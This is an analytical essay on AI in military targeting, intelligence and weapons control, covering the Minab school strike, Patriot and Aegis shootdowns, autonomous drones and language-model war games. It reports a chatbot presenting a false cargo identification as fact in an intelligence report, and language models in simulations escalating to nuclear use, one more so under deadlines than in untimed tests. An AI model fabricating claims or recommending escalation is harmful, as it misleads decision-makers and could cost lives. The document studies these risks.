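Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed and that their users may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, added that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. If so, part of the problem was the decision to hit so many targets at once.

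Maven's accuracy at recognising objects in images explains little about what went wrong at Minab, because the false label came from a database. Software that recognised every vehicle perfectly could have recommended the same building. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad conditions. Those figures conflict with Frank Whitworth's claim that the models matched or exceeded human performance.

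### The official position and the human decision

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain who was responsible, and later promised to accept the Pentagon's findings. Yet a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. No release had come to light by early December.

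Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets but insists that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held the same command, said in October that he too believed a person had made the final decision, though he did not present this as a finding of the inquiry.

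Bloomberg's account also described Maven as informing a human decision, and did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack. But if an officer saw a site that was listed as military in the database and recommended by Maven, with no mention of a school, approving it involved little independent judgement. At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses made the broader point that human approval may not ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

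### Would the strike have happened without AI?

Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the compound was probably on a list the US had compiled over decades, and that AI was mostly used to find unknown or moving targets. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), sources also thought the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

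This seems to conflict with reports that AI chose the targets. The Decoder, for example, reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, which is built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But software can recommend targets from a list that people built, so the false record could be a human mistake and still have reached commanders as an AI recommendation.

People also make this kind of mistake without AI, as in the Belgrade embassy bombing. At Minab, the main record had been wrong for about nine years, and earlier human reviews had evidently not corrected it. A slower, manual process using the same record could well have approved the same site.

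Without Maven, though, Central Command might not have hit the site that morning. As an invented example, suppose it could have prepared only 500 of the 1,000 targets for the first day, each equally likely to be chosen, and that a slower review had a 20% chance of discovering the school. The chance of a first-day strike would then be 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. It would be closer to 80% if planners considered the naval base a priority. AI could therefore make a disaster more likely without being the source of the error.

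A one-day delay could have saved most of the victims, because parents were already rushing to fetch their children and a missile the next morning might have hit an empty building. By helping the military attack so many places at once, AI may have contributed to the deaths, even if any slower plan would eventually have included the school.

Better use of AI might also have prevented the strike. Reviewers who noticed something odd could ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make the error. That is plausible for software told to look for changes, but Maven, as it was used, did not catch it.

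Maven's supporters make a similar argument about the US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who claimed the victims would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. People killed these civilians without using Maven, but nobody can tell whether software would have changed their minds. At Barisha, detecting the vehicle did not stop people from misjudging who was inside.

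On present evidence, the outdated record would probably have kept the Minab school on the target list even without AI. Maven probably increased the chance that the school was attacked on the first morning, and may have made staff less likely to check it. That second effect is less certain than the error in the record, because much of the evidence for it comes from anonymous accounts of an unpublished review.

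The review records could settle much of this. They should show whether a warning appeared for Minab, who dismissed it, and whether anyone opened a recent image. They could also show how many other first-day targets had equally old intelligence. If reviewers re-verified 90 of 100 such targets, missing the school was probably an isolated lapse, but if they re-verified none, the headquarters had decided, openly or in practice, to attack without checking.

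## How can an AI error pass into an intelligence report?

The false record behind the Minab strike was years old before any AI system used it. During the same war, a chatbot apparently produced a new false claim, which then circulated in the US military as an ordinary intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the case for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

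### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East into a chatbot. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the system combined public sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). It wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. With more help from AI, the analyst put this conclusion into the usual format for intelligence reports and circulated it.

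The military prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages from CNN in which two of its four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of those two and a third source said that aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that AI had helped to produce it and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

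CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not give the ship's destination either. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders can't tell how bad the mistake was. Industrial pumps with a possible nuclear use might have misled a human analyst too, but mistaking furniture for centrifuge parts would be a much stranger failure.

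It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Its access to classified databases suggests that it ran on a government network, but does not show who made the model. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) names OpenAI, Google and SpaceX among the companies that have agreed to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

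Nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer. The chatbot would likely have answered "What is this cargo?" differently from "Could this cargo be for a nuclear weapons programme?", and its answer may have included a warning that the analyst left out. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but an analyst with a deadline and no instructions to check the answer could have sent the same report without trusting the chatbot much.

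The many articles about the ship all go back to CNN's anonymous sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) shows that their letter also relies on public reporting and refers only to a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a falsehood that a model presents as fact.

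### How doubt and sources disappear

A summary can turn weak evidence into a firm claim. Suppose a ship's manifest lists corrosion-resistant valves and, according to a trade website, some valves of this kind can be used to enrich uranium. In an intercepted call, an unidentified speaker describes a cargo as "sensitive", but may be talking about another ship. A language model asked about the cargo might write: "The ship is carrying valves for uranium enrichment, and its operators regard the cargo as sensitive."

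Each half of that sentence has a source of some kind, but the sentence leaves out "some", "can" and the doubt about which ship the speaker meant. A reader also can't tell which half came from a public website and which from a classified intercept. Someone would have to know that these details were missing and go back to the originals to recover any of them.

Small doubts also compound when a conclusion depends on several steps. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the manifest describes the valves correctly. If it does, there is a 70% chance that the valves are the type used for enrichment, and if they are, a 70% chance that they are going to a weapons programme. The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. In US intelligence terms, each step is "likely" but the conclusion is "unlikely".

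That vocabulary comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It defines "likely" as 55–80% and "unlikely" as 20–45%. Under the directive, analysts should also explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgement. Confidence is separate from likelihood, since an analyst can think an event likely while admitting that the evidence is thin. The directive forbids combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, because readers confuse them.

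The table applies some of its requirements to the invented valves.

| Requirement | The AI summary | An acceptable version |
|---|---|---|
| State the likelihood | Presents the claim as fact | "It is unlikely that the valves are for a weapons programme" |
| Explain the confidence | Gives none | "Our confidence is low because nobody has inspected the cargo" |
| Describe the quality of sources | Treats a website and an intercept alike | Notes that the speaker is unidentified and may mean another ship |
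| Separate evidence from judgement | Runs them together | Gives the manifest entry, then the inference from it |
| Consider alternatives | Offers none | Notes that chemical plants use the same valves |

A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, calls for numbered endnotes that point to the most original suitable source and give its date, its originator and enough detail for a reader to find it. An endnote would therefore have to cite the manifest itself rather than "AI-assisted analysis of the manifest", so a sceptical officer could read the entry.

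These rules may not have covered the ship report. They apply to the intelligence agencies and any other bodies that officials designate. Special Operations Command is a military command, so they would apply to it only if officials had designated it. The sourcing directive covers only the types of report that each agency has listed. For urgent or unit-level military operations, it also lets an agency send out a report first and add the sources up to 30 days later, which could be weeks after the boarding.

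The ship analyst's second use of AI, to format the report, may have mattered as much as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look conventional. Officers have some reason to trust that format, because filling it in used to take a person who knew what belonged in each part. A finished report was therefore a rough sign that someone had thought about the evidence. Software can now produce the same layout from any text. Required fields for sources and confidence would help a little, but a language model can fill those with plausible text too.

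Schuler also cites CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. An officer who receives a report from another command may not know how it was checked or whether AI was used to write it.

### How often models get sources wrong

Error rates for language models depend heavily on the model and the task. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test of about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The companies have since replaced those models with much stronger ones, so current rates are probably lower. But intelligence material may be harder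 for models than news because it is full of fragments, abbreviations and deliberate deception.

Even a very low error rate can put errors in many reports. If a report makes 30 factual claims, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is wrong is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. At 99.9%, it falls to 3%. Most of those errors would be harmless, such as a wrong date in a background paragraph. A reviewer with little time would do best to start with the claims that the recommended action depends on. In the ship report, the action depended on the identity of the cargo.

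### Rare targets and false alarms

When analysts search for something rare, even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. The best-known example is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. In 2015 The Intercept published slides about it that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The software compared people's travel and calling habits with those of known couriers. According to the slides, one version wrongly flagged only 0.008% of innocent people if the NSA accepted missing half of the real couriers.

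The records covered about 55 million people. If the reported figures hold, 0.008% of them, or about 4,400 innocent people, would be flagged. The share of flagged people who are couriers depends on how common couriers are in the population, known as the base rate. The numbers of couriers in the table are invented.

| Real couriers among 55 million people | Couriers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flagged people who are couriers |
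|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4,400 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,400 | 53% |

Even in the top row, a flagged person has about a one in 89 chance of being a courier, compared with one in 550,000 for a randomly chosen person in the records. That is a good reason to investigate someone further, but not nearly enough to justify attacking them.

One of the people SKYNET rated most suspicious was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who travelled to meet militants because he reported on them. A slide described him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. The slides do not show that the United States attacked anyone because of a SKYNET score. The NSA had only seven known couriers for its tests, so the claim that the software would find half of all couriers is very rough.

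Base rates also matter when software screens cargo. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and software flags 90% of those ships and 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 ships, it would flag about 101, and about 100 of those would not be carrying such parts. Special Operations Command may have had a separate reason to suspect the Chinese ship, which would have made the alarm more likely to be correct. In that case, the report needed to give the reason so that readers could judge it separately from the chatbot's answer.

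### A face match as proof of identity

Face recognition poses the same problem for police. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Software run by the state police had wrongly matched a still from poor security footage with Williams's old driving-licence photograph. The match came with a notice that it was a lead and not grounds for an arrest.

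Detectives then showed a set of photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the footage but had not been in the shop during the theft. The contractor picked Williams. The police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The contractor's choice added very little evidence, although it looked like independent confirmation. The software had searched a large collection of photographs for faces like the one in the footage, so any innocent person it picked was bound to resemble the thief. Someone comparing that person with the same footage would probably see the resemblance too. Finding out where Williams had been on the day of the theft would have been an independent check. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would not arrest people solely because of a face-recognition result, or because of a photo line-up that followed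 directly from one.

Although more accurate facial recognition software makes false matches rarer, searching a larger database produces more of them. If a system wrongly matches one face in a million, a search of ten million photographs will return about ten false matches. All the matches will be wrong if the database has no photograph of the person being sought.

### What AI adds to bad intelligence

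Intelligence agencies issued false reports and struggled to express doubt long before chatbots existed. According to *ICs Struggle to Express*, an article on the CIA's website, the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting in January 1976 with percentages in two of its main report series to show how likely its judgements were to be right. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, Congress required evaluators to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty. The National Intelligence University found that Intelligence Community Directive 203 still left confidence levels undefined and that agencies used the term inconsistently.

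Press summaries can also contain errors. CNN reported that officials examined an analyst's report on the Chinese ship and discovered the use of AI. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* otherwise reads well, but it credits that discovery to an analyst, who in CNN's account was the person who caused the problem.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers", who never question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it. A chatbot's fluent answer gives a careless analyst a polished report, without the gaps and awkward wording that usually reveal careless work.

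Speed removes other chances to catch a mistake. An analyst who spends a day with shipping records may notice something that does not fit, and colleagues have time to ask questions. CNN did not report how long the ship analyst's work took, so it is unclear whether haste contributed to the error. But the planned boarding seems to have left others little time to check the report, since aircraft were in the air before anyone had checked it thoroughly.

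As with target recommendations, AI can make the average report more reliable and still increase the number of false ones, if output grows faster than the error rate falls. But it also produces more sound reports, which can be worth the extra errors. Fortune (2024) describes a Silicon Valley company that, well before the chatbot boom, used AI to search unclassified data for Chinese fentanyl traffickers and got far better results than human-only analysis. An agency that refused such tools would miss traffickers, and perhaps real weapons shipments. But The Jerusalem Post reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy aims to give leading models to three million military and civilian personnel. Most of them are not trained intelligence analysts, yet they will be able to produce text that looks like an analyst's work.

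The senators want standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency has kept human errors out of all its reports, and an agency that tried to exclude every error might withhold useful warnings. Readers would gain more from being able to see how uncertain a claim is and trace it to its source.

AI could make it easier to trace an error to its source. An analyst may forget why a document seemed important, but a chatbot can log every question, answer and file it retrieved. That log is better evidence than the model's explanation of its reasoning, which may be as unreliable as the original answer. The sourcing directive already requires agencies to keep a record of certain cited sources that might otherwise disappear, including chat transcripts, for at least a year. If that rule covered the ship report and officials followed it, the transcript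 should be available until at least the spring of 2027. It would show whether the chatbot invented a detail, misread the manifest or gave a warning that the analyst removed.

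## What goes wrong when operators supervise weapons that can fire on their own?

The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to reread a report, but a soldier in charge of an automatic air-defence battery may have about a minute. Engineers call the soldier's job supervisory control. The system finds, classifies and engages targets, while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong.

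### One minute to notice a mistake

To stop a mistaken shot, an operator must first notice one symbol among many on a radar screen. The operator must then work out why the software labelled it hostile, using its speed, height, course and response to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If those readings are inconclusive, the operator may also need to ask another unit what it can see. The operator can hold fire or abort a missile already in flight only after completing these steps.

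Suppose noticing the symbol takes 10 seconds, reading the data 15, calling headquarters 25 and stopping the engagement 5. The total is 55 seconds, which just fits into a minute. If the call has to go through a neighbouring unit and takes 40 seconds, the answer arrives too late. The operator must either fire without an answer or wait, and waiting could be fatal if the threat is real.

Long quiet periods make supervision harder. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, quotes an American general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. They lose track of what is happening while the system does the work, then need time to catch up when it fails. He therefore thinks it is unreasonable to expect anyone, however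 willing, to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles as a British Tornado jet descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet.

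The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. One was the rule for classifying targets as anti-radiation missiles. Because it was based on the many such missiles available worldwide, it was broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The inquiry thought the rule should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

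The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery. Nobody had loaded the unencrypted IFF codes that all coalition aircraft were using. The encrypted IFF system was working at the battery but not on the Tornado, probably because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

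The operators had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. This discouraged waiting, which was their most useful check because the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The crew followed the rules of engagement, so most of the responsibility for relying too much on the software lies with the people who wrote those rules, set the classification criteria and designed the training. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

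Several of the British recommendations would have taken effect before the Tornado appeared on the battery's screen. They included closer coordination of airspace, an IFF test with a controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

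The interceptor had its own seeker for the final approach. There was no ballistic missile to find, but a US Navy F/A-18 was nearby, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley disagreed, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The new safeguard had also turned an order that sounded like preparation into permission to fire.

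Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States built in the early 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works in much busier airspace, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

The Army had some warning of these problems. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, notes that operational tests before the war had shown the software misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully fix the fault, and operator training did not reflect the test results. The Army board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

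### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in the 30-day campaign and only nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles. US Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is one for every 20,500 flights, but it is 18% of the batteries' 11 engagements.

That 18% is high mainly because Iraq fired so few missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft would have made up 0.2% of the total. A crew trained for a heavy attack may therefore trust the software far too much in a war where almost everything in the sky is friendly.

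The board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions. It recommended repairing the encrypted IFF system, which had already performed poorly in exercises, sharing more information between air-defence units, and giving operators more control over engagements. In a fuller, classified version of its report, which Hawley quotes in part, the board also called for training with "unbriefed surprises".

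By 2017 the Army had added oversight of firing decisions and was teaching operators to question the software's classifications. But Hawley found that the Army had not made training much longer, and that operators still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script.

After a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 in 2003, the Air Force overcorrected by barring Patriot batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, people might have died because commanders no longer trusted the system enough.

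### What Aegis knew about Flight 655

The Patriot crews acted on false classifications, but the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had mostly correct data from Aegis when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. Kahn and colleagues claim that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, citing a 2018 magazine article. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) supports only part of that claim.

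The ship's data tapes show that Aegis tracked the airliner correctly. The plane climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, and the only IFF code the system recorded was the one the control tower had assigned to the plane. That was a Mode III code, which civilian aircraft use but military aircraft can also send. Iranian military aircraft had sent Mode III codes, and they sometimes followed commercial routes.

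The data therefore fitted an airliner, but Aegis did not identify the aircraft as one. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Operators entered the identity shown on the crew's displays. One labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy", and another later tagged it as an F-14 fighter on the large screen.

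The F-14 label came from a separate IFF display, which briefly showed a military code that Iranian F-14s had used. The operator had left the device receiving signals from around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor then checked the flight schedule and found no match, partly because the control room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved two time zones, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

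As the aircraft came closer, another crew member called out that it was descending, although that person's console should have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. He later said he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Navy medical staff suggested that stress had led the crew member who made the calls to unconsciously distort new information to fit the belief that an F-14 was attacking.

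The crew of the Vincennes gave too much weight to one momentary reading and to each other's reports, and too little to a steady record of the aircraft's height. This was not a clear case of algorithm aversion, because they were not rejecting the computer's advice. Checking was difficult because the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and sharp turns were throwing books and equipment around the control room. The large screen also could not show height in real time, so the captain depended on what people told him.

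The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the correct height would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if Aegis data had been his only source. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably had not settled the matter, because an unidentified aircraft was still heading for the ship and ignoring warnings.

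Evidence from the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, gives some support to Fogarty. Its captain noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, and some of the crew thought it was an airliner. But the Sides was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying towards it. The investigation recommended showing height on the large screen, making the IFF device follow whichever track an operator selects, and training crews in scenarios that include airliners.

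| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Flight 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | An anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile | A climbing aircraft using a code open to civilian and military aircraft |
| What the crew believed | The same | The same | An F-14 descending towards the ship |
| How the shot came about | The crew fired | The software fired after an order to ready the launchers | The captain decided to fire |
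| What might have exposed the error | Waiting, or a wider view of air traffic | A second radar that saw no missile | The height on a nearby console |

Telling every crew to trust the software less might have saved the Tornado, but the crew of the Vincennes needed to look at their system's data more. Crews of both ships and batteries would have benefited from knowing which readings were reliable and which were guesses or labels that someone had typed in.

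### The Army's way and the Navy's way

Kahn and colleagues use these accidents to compare how the Army runs Patriot with how the Navy runs Aegis. The two systems can do much the same things automatically. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify each track, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards people, and conclude that neither approach prevents every accident.

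That conclusion is sound, but the evidence for the contrast is uneven. The Navy training manual they quote dates from 1991, so it isn't evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988. It also contains a warning that IFF equipment may be faulty, followed by an instruction to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. A crew can therefore doubt its equipment and still be quick to fire.

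Three shootdowns in 15 years also cannot show which approach leads to fewer deaths. The two services faced different threats, and a useful comparison would include the attacks each system stopped and the friendly aircraft its operators correctly spared.

### When people are too slow

The strongest argument for letting weapons fire on their own is the need to defend against a mass attack. Suppose 40 missiles arrive over four minutes and a crew needs 15 seconds to approve each shot. The crew can approve only 16 shots, so 24 missiles go unopposed. If interceptors hit 90% of their targets, about two more get through, for a total of about 26. In automatic mode, with enough interceptors for all 40, about four would get through. Most commanders would accept some risk to friendly aircraft to stop 22 more missiles.

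The crew could keep up by approving shots in batches, but then they would barely be checking them. Hawley has long warned against Patriot's automatic mode, but he supports using it against such attacks. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little can hold it back until it fails.

The Defense Science Board reported that in 2003 Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But even nine successes out of nine would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%, and these missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight.

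Automatic fire is easiest to justify when the targets look nothing like friendly ones, the sky is clear of other aircraft and a delay would be fatal. Commanders can create some of these conditions in advance by keeping aircraft to safe corridors. Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles is not enough, since the shot that destroyed the F/A-18 was aimed at a supposed ballistic missile.

### Drones that nobody can call back

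Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, but operators of some drones can't call off an attack. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to steer small attack drones, and a drone flying low can also lose its signal behind a hill. Developers have responded with software that steers the drone on its final approach. The pilot marks a target on the video, and the drone tracks it and flies towards it even if the link fails. Other weapons search an area for anything that matches a programmed type of target. One of these, Israel's Harpy, is a drone designed to find radars and dive into them, and it has been in use for decades.

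Once a drone loses its link to the pilot, the pilot can't see its camera feed or send it a new command. If a bus pulls up beside the target or the software starts tracking the wrong lorry, nobody can intervene. Reliance on the drone therefore begins with the decision to launch it or to let the software take over.

How much can go wrong once an operator can no longer intervene depends partly on how long the drone keeps flying. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. One that searches for half an hour is out of reach for 100 times as long, and in that time ambulances could arrive or troops could surrender. Before launching a drone like that, a commander would need to know what else in the area might match the target, how long the intelligence will stay accurate and what the drone will do if it finds nothing.

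A drone's hit rate is a poor measure of how well its pilot chooses targets, because guidance software can raise the rate without improving those choices. In an invented example, 30% of drones reach the object their pilot has marked, and guidance software raises this to 70%. A unit that wants to hit 21 objects now needs 30 drones instead of 70, which is a large military advantage. But if pilots mark the wrong object one time in 20, about one of the 21 hits is still a mistake.

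Testing has to replace some human supervision, and it takes many trials to show that an error is rare enough. If a drone attacks no wrong targets in 300 independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an army that launched 10,000 such drones would hit about 100 wrong targets. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without a mistake. Snow, new decoys or a software update could invalidate some of those results.

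Test results also have to reach the people who decide on launches, but those showing Patriot's classification errors did not. The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. A single command could collect failure reports from every unit and share them with the others. But it could also give every unit the same unsuitable default setting, as the Army did with Patriot.

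## Could AI advice push leaders into a war?

A president who believes a false assessment may start a war, which would do more harm than a Patriot crew shooting down a friendly aircraft because it believed a false radar track. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe two ways AI could contribute to starting a war. An automatic defence, such as a program that answers cyberattacks, could begin hostilities before any leader had decided to fight. AI could also influence leaders who still make the decision themselves, by predicting an adversary's next move or recommending a response.

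The danger of AI advice depends on how often it favours force and how leaders respond to it. Suppose leaders face 100 crises and would attack in 20 of them without AI. An AI adviser agrees with them in 84 cases. In 12 it recommends an attack they would not have made, and in four it recommends restraint when they would have attacked. If leaders follow the AI in half of each kind of disagreement, they attack 24 times. If they follow it only when it recommends restraint, they attack 16 times. The same hawkish adviser can therefore lead to more wars or fewer. War games played by language models can help estimate how often an AI adviser would disagree with leaders in each direction, but they don't show when leaders would follow its advice.

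### Crises played by language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. One model played all eight countries in each game, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten games for each combination, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

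All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the course of a game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1–0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7%.

A positive score on this scale does not necessarily mean war is coming. Posturing scores 4, so a country that makes one peaceful move and one show of strength scores +2. The prompts also gave some countries ambitions to change the world order, even in the scenario that began without a conflict. Rivera and colleagues warn that the prompts probably affected their results, which they call a proof of concept.

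In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the conflict-free scenario with one small model, adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think privately about de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57%, and nuclear strikes fell from about six in ten games to none. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Results from one model are limited evidence for that conclusion, and their score did not record whether the countries achieved any of their other goals.

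*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) pitted much newer models against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

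Payne ran 21 games totaling 329 turns. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table counts each model's games, including those in which an accident pushed the model to a higher level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
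| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play most. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against the other models and usually stopped short of using nuclear weapons. With one, it won six of eight games and used nuclear weapons in all of them. A safety test without time pressure could therefore have made it look far more restrained than it was.

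The rules explain some of this violence. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A human playing to win might also have refused to make concessions. In some scenarios, the model was told that its opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders was described as a dramatic risk-taker. Nuclear actions also carried a 5–15% chance of an accident that made them more severe. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from such accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

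Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same rules, and that each played both countries. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it does not show how often any model would use nuclear weapons if the rules rewarded compromise.

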